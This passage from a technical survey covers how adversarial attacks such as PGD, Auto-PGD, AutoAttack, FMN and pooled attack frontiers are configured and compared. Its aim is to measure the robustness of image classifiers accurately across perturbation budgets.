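α = ε / (z√T).

An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so z is about 4.36. In practice, Godfrey and colleagues doubled both step sizes because they worried more about steps being too small than too large.

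| Rule | Step, T = 10 | Step, T = 100 | Total length, T = 10 | Total length, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/T | 10% of ε | 1% of ε | ε | ε |
| 2ε/T | 20% | 2% | 2ε | 2ε |
| 2.5ε/T | 25% | 2.5% | 2.5ε | 2.5ε |
| Fixed fraction, ε/10 | 10% | 10% | ε | 10ε |
| Random walk, ℓ2, doubled | 63% | 20% | 6.3ε | 20ε |
| Random walk, ℓ∞ on ImageNet, doubled | 15% | 4.6% | 1.5ε | 4.6ε |

Godfrey and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is almost certainly false and treat the rule as a rough estimate. Successive gradients often point in similar directions, so the real path is usually straighter than a random walk, and the steps are larger than needed just to reach the edge of the budget. The ℓ∞ step, though, is sized so that only the furthest-moving value reaches the edge, while a typical value in the random walk gets 23% of the way there, or 46% if the step is doubled. With their 16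 steps, the doubled ℓ∞ step on ImageNet is about 0.115ε, less than the 0.156ε from the 2.5ε/T rule.

### Why the best fraction can also change

All of these rules make the step proportional to ε, which solves the reach problem. They don't keep the quality of the search constant, because the loss surface doesn't stretch with the budget. A step of ε/4 is 2/255 when ε = 8/255 and 8/255 when ε = 32/255. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, a single step of 8/255 left accuracy about ten points higher than twenty steps of 2/255, so the loss already curves noticeably over a distance of 8/255. This suggests that large budgets may need more steps, each a smaller fraction of ε, although the best choice depends on the model.

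*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested six step sizes for PGD: ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75. Each run took 150 steps, so even the smallest step size gives a total length of 2ε. All six therefore meet the reach condition from any starting point, and any differences between them must come from how well they search. The paper chose ε/10 for ℓ∞, ε/4 for ℓ2 and ε/2 for ℓ1, and used these fractions at every budget.

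They chose the fractions that worked best on average over several models and budgets. Like setting B in the earlier worked example, these fractions can still perform worse than others at individual budgets.

One of their experiments shows how much the fraction can matter. They attacked the defence that assigns images to fixed points, which Tramèr and colleagues had also broken, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The model's scores were so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanished, and PGD left 90.2% robust accuracy with steps of either ε/10 or ε/2. They then divided the scores by a million, which restored the gradient without changing any prediction. After that, steps of ε/10, the default for ℓ∞, left 12.9% robust accuracy, and steps of ε/2 left 2.5%.

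### Steps, restarts and starting points

The effect of adding steps depends on the step-size rule. With a fixed step size α, more steps let the attack move farther, so the number of steps T has to grow with ε. With a step size that is a fixed fraction of ε, more steps give the attack a longer path and more chances to change direction. With a step size of 2.5ε/T, the total path length stays the same and each step gets smaller. An evaluator who raises T to check whether an attack has converged should therefore note which of these effects applies.

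If the step size α scales with ε, the attack can reach the edge of a larger budget in the same number of steps. More steps may still help, because the attack has a larger and more curved region to search. They rarely hurt, so an evaluator can choose a number that is enough at the largest budget and use it at every budget. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy 1.4 points lower with 100 steps than with 40 when using one start, and 1.1 points lower when using twenty. On CIFAR-10 they stopped at 20 steps because other settings did not lower accuracy significantly further.

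Restarts can help much more at some budgets than at others. Croce and Hein ran PGD with one start and with 100 starts on the same MNIST model, which was trained at ε = 0.3.

| ε | Robust accuracy, 1 start | Robust accuracy, 100 starts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 95.0% | 93.7% | 1.3 points |
| 0.25 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 |
| 0.30 | 91.3% | 87.6% | 3.7 |
| 0.325 | 74.9% | 64.7% | 10.2 |
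| 0.35 | 32.1% | 13.8% | 18.3 |

An evaluator who tested restarts only at a budget of 0.20 would conclude that they were hardly worth the compute, and by skipping them would overestimate accuracy at 0.35 by 18 points. The pattern was much weaker on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where using 100 starts lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points at budgets up to 8/255 and by 3.4 points at 10/255.

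These gains are possible even though Mądry and colleagues found very similar final losses when they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images. An image counts as broken only when the attack pushes it across a decision boundary. If the final losses cluster close to the level where that happens, small differences between runs decide the result. More images are likely to be in this position at budgets where the curve falls steeply.

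The choice of starting point matters most when there are few steps. Mądry and colleagues compared ordinary FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a version that first makes a small random change to the input. On their large adversarially trained model, the random change weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 56.1% to 60.3%. On the same network with ordinary training, it strengthened the attack, lowering accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%. With many steps, an evaluator can start from both the original input and random points. The random starts should cover the whole region at each ε, and the steps should then add up to at least 2ε.

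### The loss function

The budget doesn't appear in the loss function, so there is no formula for adjusting the loss to ε. The main alternative to cross-entropy is the margin loss, which *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) defines as the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score. Mądry and colleagues found little difference between cross-entropy and a loss of this kind at their training budgets. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy after forty steps was 0.8 points higher with the margin-type loss than with cross-entropy.

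A loss that works at small budgets may fail at larger ones. Croce and Hein compared PGD on cross-entropy with FAB, their own attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. They gave each attack 100 starts and used ℓ2 budgets on a CIFAR-10 network with ℓ∞ adversarial training.

| ℓ2 budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under FAB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64.4% | 64.4% |
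| 0.50 | 48.0% | 48.2% |
| 0.75 | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| 1.00 | 33.8% | 21.4% |
| 1.25 | 33.2% | 11.2% |

PGD's curve is nearly flat from 1.00 to 1.25. Limited reach can't be the cause, because its 150 steps of ε/4 add up to 37.5ε. A vanishing cross-entropy gradient is a plausible explanation, since PGD seems to fail on a third of the images at any budget, but the comparison changes the whole attack and so can't isolate the effect of the loss. An evaluator who finds a plateau should check the reach condition first, because that takes one multiplication, and then try another loss or another attack.

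Mądry and colleagues had a similar problem on MNIST. The first version of their paper reported good accuracy for their ℓ∞-trained model under ℓ2 attacks, even at ε = 4.5. In the later version, PGD with steps of 2.5ε/100 still found no adversarial examples at that budget, and they concluded that PGD greatly overestimated the model's robustness. The model was much weaker against an attack that doesn't use gradients. They suspected that the network had learned to cut off small changes in pixel values, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient. Step-size rules can't help when the gradient doesn't point in a useful direction.

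### The Carlini–Wagner constant

The Carlini–Wagner attack, or C&W, has no perturbation budget as an input. Its ℓ2 version looks for a small perturbation that fools the model by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · m(x + δ),

where m is the right class's lead over the best wrong class, counted as zero once the model is wrong. The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and fooling the model.

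A linear model shows how this constant is connected to the budget. Suppose an image is at distance R from the decision boundary, and the right class's lead falls by s for each unit moved towards it. After moving a distance t, the attack has a total cost of t² + c·s·(R − t). The cost is lowest at t = cs/2, unless the image reaches the boundary before that. The attack therefore succeeds only if

c ≥ 2R/s.

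Images further from the boundary need a larger c. With s = 10 and c = 0.1, the attack moves an image by at most 0.5 and misses every image that needs a larger perturbation. The robustness curve is then correct up to ε = 0.5 and flat beyond it, as it would be if PGD could move no further than 0.5.

Evaluators avoid this by searching for a suitable c for each image. Keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image then gives the whole curve, as in the best effort mode of Maho and colleagues. If the search is thorough, c doesn't need separate tuning at each ε. But *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that the search makes C&W slow and often requires thousands of iterations. On CIFAR-10, *Diversity can be Transferred* started from c = 0.01 and allowed 10 search steps and 100 iterations. Croce and Hein allowed 40 search steps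 and 10,000 iterations. If a search stops before it finds a large enough c, the images it misses will mostly be the ones that need large perturbations.

### How much a wide search over settings can gain

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) tuned every attack they compared. They tried up to 96 settings per attack, the most for C&W, and ran each setting five times on every image. When they plotted attack strength against the number of model queries, they chose the best setting again at each point on the curve. This applies per-budget tuning to the compute budget instead of ε.

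For ℓ∞ attacks, they used one perturbation budget per model and scenario, at which the strongest attack left about 50% accuracy. On the MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.33, tuned PGD left 60.1% accuracy. PGD with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each input value, left 53.4%. Their own attack, which starts from an image that already fools the model and follows the decision boundary back towards the original, left 49.1%. On the CIFAR-10 model at ε = 0.03, the three attacks were almost equal, at 57.1%, 57.1% and 57.0%.

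On MNIST, changing how PGD takes its steps gained almost seven points even after a wide search over settings. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein proposed a year later, also changes the step size during the run. The boundary-following attack had an even larger advantage under ℓ2, where its median perturbation on the same MNIST model was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for tuned C&W.

Brendel and colleagues also tested their attacks with fewer repetitions and poorly chosen settings, and found them less sensitive to poor settings than existing attacks. They attribute this partly to their method having a single setting, the largest distance it may move in one step. It needs neither a trade-off constant like C&W's nor a fixed budget like PGD's.

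## Attacks that set their own step size

Auto-PGD, a version of PGD from Croce and Hein, requires the evaluator to choose only the perturbation budget and the number of iterations. Its initial step size equals the width of the allowed region, and it halves the step size when progress stalls.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

The initial step size η is 2ε, so the attack has full reach at any budget after a single step.

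From the second step onwards, Auto-PGD adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move:

z = Π(x + η · sign(∇L(x, y)))

x_new = Π(x + 0.75 · (z − x) + 0.25 · (x − x_previous)).

Suppose ε is eight levels and a pixel value has just moved from its original level to +8, but the gradient now points the other way. A plain step of 16 levels would take the value to −8. Auto-PGD takes three quarters of that move (−12) and adds a quarter of the previous move (+2). The value ends up at −2, so even very long steps can reach points between the corners of the region.

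The attack reviews its progress at checkpoints, after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the iterations. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The condition on the best loss catches runs that cycle without making progress. A run that repeatedly raises the loss slightly on three steps and loses the whole gain on the fourth has raised the loss on exactly 75% of its steps, so the 75% rule alone would let it continue indefinitely.

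After halving the step size, Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss found so far. Shorter steps cover a smaller neighbourhood, and Croce and Hein reason that this neighbourhood should surround that point.

The table shows the smallest step size that the attack can have reached after each checkpoint, if it halves the step every time.

| Checkpoint, 100 iterations | Checkpoint, 1,000 iterations | Smallest possible step | In levels, ε = 8/255 | In levels, ε = 32/255 |
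|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | 2ε | 16 | 64 |
| 22 | 220 | ε | 8 | 32 |
| 41 | 410 | ε/2 | 4 | 16 |
| 57 | 570 | ε/4 | 2 | 8 |
| 70 | 700 | ε/8 | 1 | 4 |
| 80 | 800 | ε/16 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 87 | 870 | ε/32 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 93 | 930 | ε/64 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 990 | ε/128 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Auto-PGD's step size scales with ε, and its schedule lengthens with the number of iterations, so a longer run spends more iterations on large steps. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher.

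Like any step size proportional to ε, this schedule may be too coarse at large budgets. Suppose a model's loss is so curved that only steps of 1/255 or less make progress. With 100 iterations, Auto-PGD can take at most 78 steps that small at ε = 1/255, 30 at 8/255 and 13 at 32/255. An evaluator can compensate by allowing more iterations at large budgets, but Auto-PGD doesn't set the number of iterations automatically.

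### Auto-PGD against hand-picked steps

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts.

They ran the comparison with cross-entropy, the margin loss, and their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified input, DLR is the negative of the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Scores of 10, 8 and 5 give −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by a million still gives −0.4, so very large scores alone can't make this loss's gradient vanish.

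| Loss | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The right-hand column is the harder test, because picking the best of six versions for each model amounts to tuning with six times the compute. Auto-PGD still won on about three quarters of the models or more, but its average gains over a sensible fixed step were only one or two points.

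Auto-PGD lost to fixed-step PGD by more than a point mainly on defences that distort the gradient, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. On one such defence, cross-entropy PGD left 69.6% robust accuracy with steps of ε/10 and 61.0% with steps of 2ε, while Auto-PGD left 67.8%. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with huge steps acts as a partly informed random search, which works better than following a misleading gradient. Auto-PGD starts with the same huge steps but then shortens them. A combination of different attacks brought the same model down to 26.9%, so all three figures are well above its true robust accuracy.

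### AutoAttack's four members

That combination is AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's program for testing robustness without tuning. The standard version runs four attacks in this order:

1. **APGD-CE** is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. It accepts any wrong label and runs once, for 100 iterations.
2. **APGD-T** is Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR. It makes nine runs of 100 iterations, one towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
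3. **FAB-T** is the targeted form of FAB. It also makes nine runs of 100 iterations.
4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries. *Square Attack* (2019) describes how each perturbation stays close to the maximum size allowed, so the changes grow with ε.

Each of the four attacks runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, which amounts to selecting an attack for each example. Apart from random variation, the order of the attacks affects the compute used but not the final robust accuracy.

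*Less is more* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each member adds by attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The table compares an adversarially trained network with a model whose defence relies on obscuring its gradients, in runs without random starting points.

| Attacks run so far | Success rate, adversarially trained | Queries per image | Success rate, obscured gradients |
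|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, FAB-T and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the queries but didn't break the model on any additional inputs. The pattern was almost the same on two other robust models. On the model with obscured gradients, however, Square Attack added 11 points. Evaluators usually can't know beforehand which kind of model they are testing, so dropping FAB-T and Square Attack is risky for an unfamiliar defence.

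### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic models from recent papers, mostly at the budgets those papers had chosen. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. The median drop across all 49 was 3.9 points. The largest was for an MNIST model, from a reported 64.25% to zero.

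The one exception was a CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack, compared with the 52.81% its designers reported. They had used an attack that took much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defences with random components. They changed the attacks to average 20 gradient computations at each step, because a single gradient depends partly on chance. Accuracy fell below the reported figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

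These results don't isolate the benefit of automatic step sizes. APGD-CE, which keeps the usual loss and changes mainly how PGD takes its steps, beat the published evaluation on only 21 of the 49 models. APGD-T, which also changes the loss and targets particular classes, did so on 45. Some published figures came from a subset of test images, so the smaller differences are noisier. The re-evaluation still shows that many research groups had tested their own defences with weak attacks, and that one set of attack settings could reveal this across four datasets.

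### What stays fixed when ε changes

AutoAttack passes ε to all four attacks but keeps most settings the same at every budget.

| Attack | Same at every ε | Scales with ε |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE and APGD-T | 100 iterations per run, number of runs, loss, momentum, checkpoint percentages, 75% rule | Initial step of 2ε, region for random starts |
| FAB-T | 100 iterations per run, nine target classes | Region for random starts, which covers half the budget |
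| Square Attack | 5,000 queries, one start, initial patch-size setting of 0.8, schedule for shrinking the patches | Size of the change inside each patch |

In a slightly modified copy of the code on Hugging Face, the settings likewise depend on the chosen version and the norm. Under ℓ1, for example, APGD-CE gets five starts and APGD-T targets five classes instead of nine. The code does not give any attack more iterations, restarts or queries at a larger ε.

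Some of these constants are compromises. Square Attack follows a patch schedule designed for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, so it never reaches the schedule's second half. This mattered on k-Winners-Take-All, where 10,000 queries and ten restarts lowered robust accuracy under Square Attack from 20.44% to 8.0%. The 8.0% figure comes from a sample of 500 images.

### When the standard version is unsuitable

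In 2021 Croce and Hein added automatic checks for models that the standard version may not test properly. Before the attacks begin, the program checks for several problems:

- The model gives different answers when it receives the same input twice.
- Its outputs look like probabilities instead of raw scores, which can make gradients vanish.
- It runs an optimisation or computes gradients while making a prediction.
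- It has too few classes for the targeted attacks.

After the attacks finish, the program also checks whether Square Attack broke inputs that the gradient attacks missed. If it did, the gradients are probably misleading, and the evaluator should design an attack for that defence.

*AutoAttack*, the program's documentation (Croce and Hein, 2020), describes a separate version for randomised defences. This version runs Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and with the DLR loss, averaging 20 gradients per step. The documentation also describes AutoAttack+, which takes more compute and uses five restarts for several attacks.

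The checks can miss a problem if every attack in AutoAttack fails in the same way. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes image classifiers with an extra network in front. The whole model was differentiable, yet it resisted PGD and all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including FAB. The paper attributes this to gradient masking, in which the gradient is no longer a useful guide for the attack. Tramèr and colleagues had already found defences that kept some accuracy under AutoAttack but almost none under an attack designed for the specific defence.

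None of the checks compares results across budgets. If 100 iterations are enough at 8/255 but too few at 32/255, an evaluator who plots a curve will get no warning.

### Faster successors

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tried to get the same results with less compute. Their attack adapts to a model using its earlier successes on that model, but it isn't redesigned for the defence or retuned at each ε.

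Adaptive Auto Attack builds on an existing way to choose starting points. That method draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each class and then alters the image so that the class scores change in roughly that pattern. Liu and colleagues found that on each of 11 models, the patterns that led to successful attacks were biased in a particular direction. The attack therefore uses random patterns in its first round, records which ones worked, and favours similar patterns in later rounds.

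On seven of the 11 models, learned patterns lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points compared with random patterns. The reduction was larger on a few unusual defences. On one, robust accuracy was 42.5% with random patterns, 40.0% with learned patterns, and 55.5% with deliberately reversed patterns.

The attack also drops images that seem hard to break. At the start of each round, it ranks the images by loss and skips those with the lowest loss. It skips none at first, then 10% more each round up to 90%, and finally 97%. The saved compute goes to the remaining images, and the number of iterations per round rises from 25 to 50.

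Its step size starts at ε in each round and falls towards zero along a cosine curve. The curve scales with ε but does not depend on whether the loss is improving, which Auto-PGD monitors at its checkpoints.

Adaptive Auto Attack gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 models tested, by 0.1 points on average. It used about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. The main results used budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, so they don't show how well its schedule for discarding images works at other budgets. Where many images are close to being misclassified, attacking only 3% of images in the last rounds could miss some of them.

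Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, let the attack temporarily leave the allowed region. They reasoned that a path outside the region might lead to successful perturbations that a search confined to it would miss.

At ε = 8/255, the attack starts with steps of four levels and a temporary limit of 12 levels. After ten iterations the limit returns to eight. It later drops to four for a single iteration, as a partial restart, then returns to eight. This cycle takes 30 iterations. The next cycle uses steps of two levels and temporary limits of ten and six, and each later cycle halves the steps again. After every iteration, the attack tests a copy of the image clipped to the real budget of eight levels, so any success it reports is within that budget.

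Pan and colleagues tested the method on 105 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Robust accuracy was lower under their method than under AutoAttack on 95 of the models, usually by around 0.1 points. Their method also used 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. Evaluating the leaderboard's top two CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack takes about 115 and 177 hours on one V100 graphics processor, so the reduction matters to anyone who wants results at several budgets.

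The relaxation explains the small gain in strength but probably not most of the speed. On the top CIFAR-10 model, the attack left 73.59% robust accuracy with relaxation. Without it, and with other settings unchanged, the figure was 73.71%, the same as AutoAttack's. Much of the speed probably comes from other choices, such as trying fewer target classes, leaving out Square Attack, and restarting only on images that had come close to being misclassified.

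The gain was small but not just luck. On one model, the new attack succeeded on 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on ten of them every time.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) instead changes the loss to one based on a margin between class probabilities. Its combined attack was stronger and faster than AutoAttack but needs full access to the model, so it has no equivalent of Square Attack for cases where gradients are misleading.

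### The case for a fixed protocol

AutoAttack remains the usual standard despite these faster alternatives, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it that way. Its main advantage is that groups testing different models at the same ε run the same attack. If each group chose its own settings, a difference in robust accuracy might only reflect how hard each had searched. A fixed protocol also takes the choice of settings away from a defence's designers, who have little incentive to search hard for ones that break it.

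The same convenience makes AutoAttack attractive for robustness curves. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used it at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it at several budgets and gave fixed hyperparameters as one reason for its popularity. AutoAttack is also often much stronger than a single attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 model had 51.31% robust accuracy at 8/255 under fifty-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

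However, "parameter-free" attacks still contain constants that someone chose, even though the evaluator doesn't have to set them. Liu and colleagues define the term as not needing to fine-tune parameters for every new defence. At the standard budgets, these constants work well on adversarially trained models, where newer attacks gain only about a tenth of a point. This is weak evidence that they work well at budgets far from 8/255, where researchers have compared these attacks much less often.

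Because AutoAttack's settings are fixed, designers who keep adjusting their models until it fails may end up with models that resist those settings better than they resist attacks in general. According to a copy of RobustBench's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard accepts results from adaptive attacks partly for this reason. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

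Evaluators can tune attacks and keep results comparable by publishing the standard AutoAttack result at each ε alongside a second result that adds further runs, such as Auto-PGD with more iterations at large budgets or Square Attack with more queries. If an example counts as robust only when every run fails on it, the second robust accuracy can't be higher than the first, and the difference shows how much the fixed settings missed at that budget.

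## Minimum-norm attacks and the attack frontier

An AutoAttack run covers one budget, so a robustness curve with ten points takes ten runs. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, so one run over the test set gives robust accuracy at every ε. The Carlini–Wagner attack and FAB are minimum-norm attacks.

### A curve from five distances

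The curve comes from one distance per image, the size of the smallest successful perturbation the attack found, as in the best effort mode of Maho and colleagues. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. An image that the attack never breaks has an infinite distance.

Suppose attack A runs on five images under ℓ∞ and finds distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 levels out of 255. Robust accuracy starts at 80% because the model gets the first image wrong without an attack. It falls to 60% at two levels, 40% at five, 20% at nine and zero at 14. The evaluator can find robust accuracy at eight levels without rerunning the attack, by counting the larger distances. Two of the five distances are above eight, so robust accuracy is 40%.

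Suppose a second attack, B, finds distances of 0, 3, 4, 12 and 10 on the same images. With a budget of two levels, A is stronger because it leaves 60% robust accuracy and B leaves 80%. With a budget of four levels, A still leaves 60% but B leaves 40%, so B is stronger. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) cites such reversals as a reason to compare attacks over whole curves.

### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

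*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) describes FMN, an attack that works like PGD but changes the budget ε as it runs. At every iteration, it adjusts ε, takes a gradient step, and projects the result back into the region that the new ε allows.

The adjustment depends on the lead L, which is the right class's score minus the highest wrong-class score. A negative L means that the perturbed image fools the model. There are three cases:

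- **The attack has not fooled the model yet.** FMN estimates the distance to the decision boundary as if the model were linear, and sets ε to the current perturbation size plus that estimate. Under ℓ∞, the estimate is L divided by the sum of the absolute gradient values.
- **An earlier perturbation fooled the model, but the current one doesn't.** The budget is probably slightly too small, so FMN enlarges it to ε(1 + γ).
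- **The current perturbation fools the model.** FMN records it if it is the smallest so far. It then shrinks the budget to ε(1 − γ), or to the smallest recorded size if that is lower.

Suppose the correct class leads by 3, and changing every pixel value by one level in the harmful direction would cut the lead by 0.3. FMN sets ε to 3 / 0.3 = 10 levels. If the attack succeeds and γ is 5%, FMN lowers ε to 9.5 levels. If it succeeds again, FMN lowers ε to about 9.0, and if it then fails, FMN raises ε back to about 9.5. These changes get smaller during the run because γ shrinks along a cosine curve. Meanwhile, the gradient steps move the image along the boundary towards points closer to the original.

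Because ε adapts to each image, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a step size for each budget. FMN still has settings, including the initial gradient step, the initial γ and the number of iterations, and choosing them poorly can leave its curve too high.

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD at fixed budgets, the task PGD was designed for. They tuned both attacks on 20 ImageNet images and gave each 1,000 queries. On a ResNet-18 network, FMN succeeded on 38.4% of images under ℓ1, compared with 31.4% for PGD. The figures were 65.8% and 61.7% under ℓ2, and 55.2% and 51.0% under ℓ∞. Both that network and the second one they tested were undefended, and the ℓ∞ budget was only a tenth of a pixel level, so the comparison is weak evidence about robust models. On an MNIST model trained for provable robustness, the older ℓ2 attack DDN found a smaller median perturbation than FMN (0.79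 compared with 0.94). Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN.

### Searching over ε with a fixed-budget attack

An evaluator can also get distances from an attack that needs a budget by running it at different values of ε to find the smallest one that succeeds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) does this separately for each image. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at one value of ε, doubling it after a failure and halving it after a success, until it has one budget that fails and one that works. A binary search then narrows the interval between them.

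Suppose an attack can break an image at 5.3 levels or more. The ten runs go as follows.

| Run | ε in levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails |
| 2 | 2 | fails |
| 3 | 4 | fails |
| 4 | 8 | succeeds |
| 5 | 6 | succeeds |
| 6 | 5 | fails |
| 7 | 5.5 | succeeds |
| 8 | 5.25 | fails |
| 9 | 5.375 | succeeds |
| 10 | 5.3125 | succeeds |

The answer is within a sixteenth of a level of the correct one, but each run has to be short. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 queries per image for the whole search, which leaves 200 for each run, or about 100 gradient steps. A minimum-norm attack can use all 2,000 queries, or 1,000 steps, in one continuous search. The binary search also assumes that an attack that fails at one budget will fail at every smaller one. If the attack had failed by bad luck at six levels, all later runs would have used budgets between six and eight.

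### Pooling attacks

An evaluator who has run several attacks on the same images can combine their results in two ways. One is to take the lowest robust accuracy that any attack achieves at each budget, which amounts to choosing the best attack again at every ε. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) call this envelope the Pareto Ensemble Attack in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*.

The attack frontier uses the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. For attacks A and B together, these distances are 0, 2, 4, 9 and 10 levels.

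| ε in levels | Attack A | Attack B | Envelope | Attack frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 9 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The two methods differ at a budget of ten levels, where attacks A and B each leave one image unbroken, but each breaks the one the other misses. The frontier selects the best attack for each image at every budget, so it can never lie above the envelope.

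Sheatsley and colleagues built a large pool of attacks by splitting known ones into interchangeable parts and recombining them. They used four loss functions, three ways of weighting input features, three norms and four optimisers. A random start and a change of variables that keeps values in range could each be on or off. The combinations gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and no attack was the strongest at every budget.

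Their budget can also include compute, by adding θ times the running time to the perturbation size, where θ sets how much the attacker cares about speed. With θ = 0, the budget is the usual ε. A slow attack uses up budget when θ is larger, even if its perturbations are tiny, so the envelope mixes perturbation size with compute.

Their results on MNIST show why a single point on the curve is a poor basis for ranking attacks. Under ℓ2, FAB and an older attack called DeepFool both sharply reduced accuracy with very little perturbation. But when Sheatsley and colleagues ranked attacks by the budget needed to bring accuracy below 1%, both counted as complete failures because the model still classified a few images correctly.

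They also found that a ranking of attacks on one model may not carry over to another. The ten best ℓ2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. An evaluator who picks a few attacks by testing them on undefended models could therefore miss most of the attacks that work best against robust models.

### The Attack Optimality Index

A pool also provides a reference for judging each attack in it. Cinà and colleagues proposed a score based on areas under robustness curves, and Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index, or AOI:

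AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the frontier).

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy without an attack, and ε_min is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε_min. An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at ρ(0), so the area under its curve is ρ(0) · ε_min and its AOI is 0. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere has an AOI of 1, or 100%.

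The area under a curve up to ε_min equals the average distance over all images, if any distance above ε_min counts as ε_min. In the five-image example, ε_min is 10 levels and ρ(0) · ε_min is 8. The frontier's distances average 5.0. A's average 5.2, with its distance of 14 counted as 10, and B's average 5.4. A's AOI is (8 − 5.2)/(8 − 5) = 93%, and B's is 87%.

High AOI values can be misleading because the hardest image in the sample sets ε_min. Suppose the fifth image had needed 30 levels under both attacks. A's distance would still exceed the frontier's only on the third image, by one level, so the difference in average distance would still be 0.2, but A's AOI would rise from 93% to 99%. Small differences in AOI between attacks on the same model can therefore matter, and an AOI of 99% doesn't mean that an attack misses 1% of images.

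Cinà and colleagues used the score to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, with default settings and 2,000 queries per image. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the four best attacks were all fixed-budget attacks run with the search over ε. Targeted Auto-PGD came first with an average of 97.6%, while PDPGD, the best attack designed to minimise the norm, scored 90.8%. Splitting the queries into short runs therefore doesn't have to make an attack weak. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so other attacks could improve on even the best one for some images.

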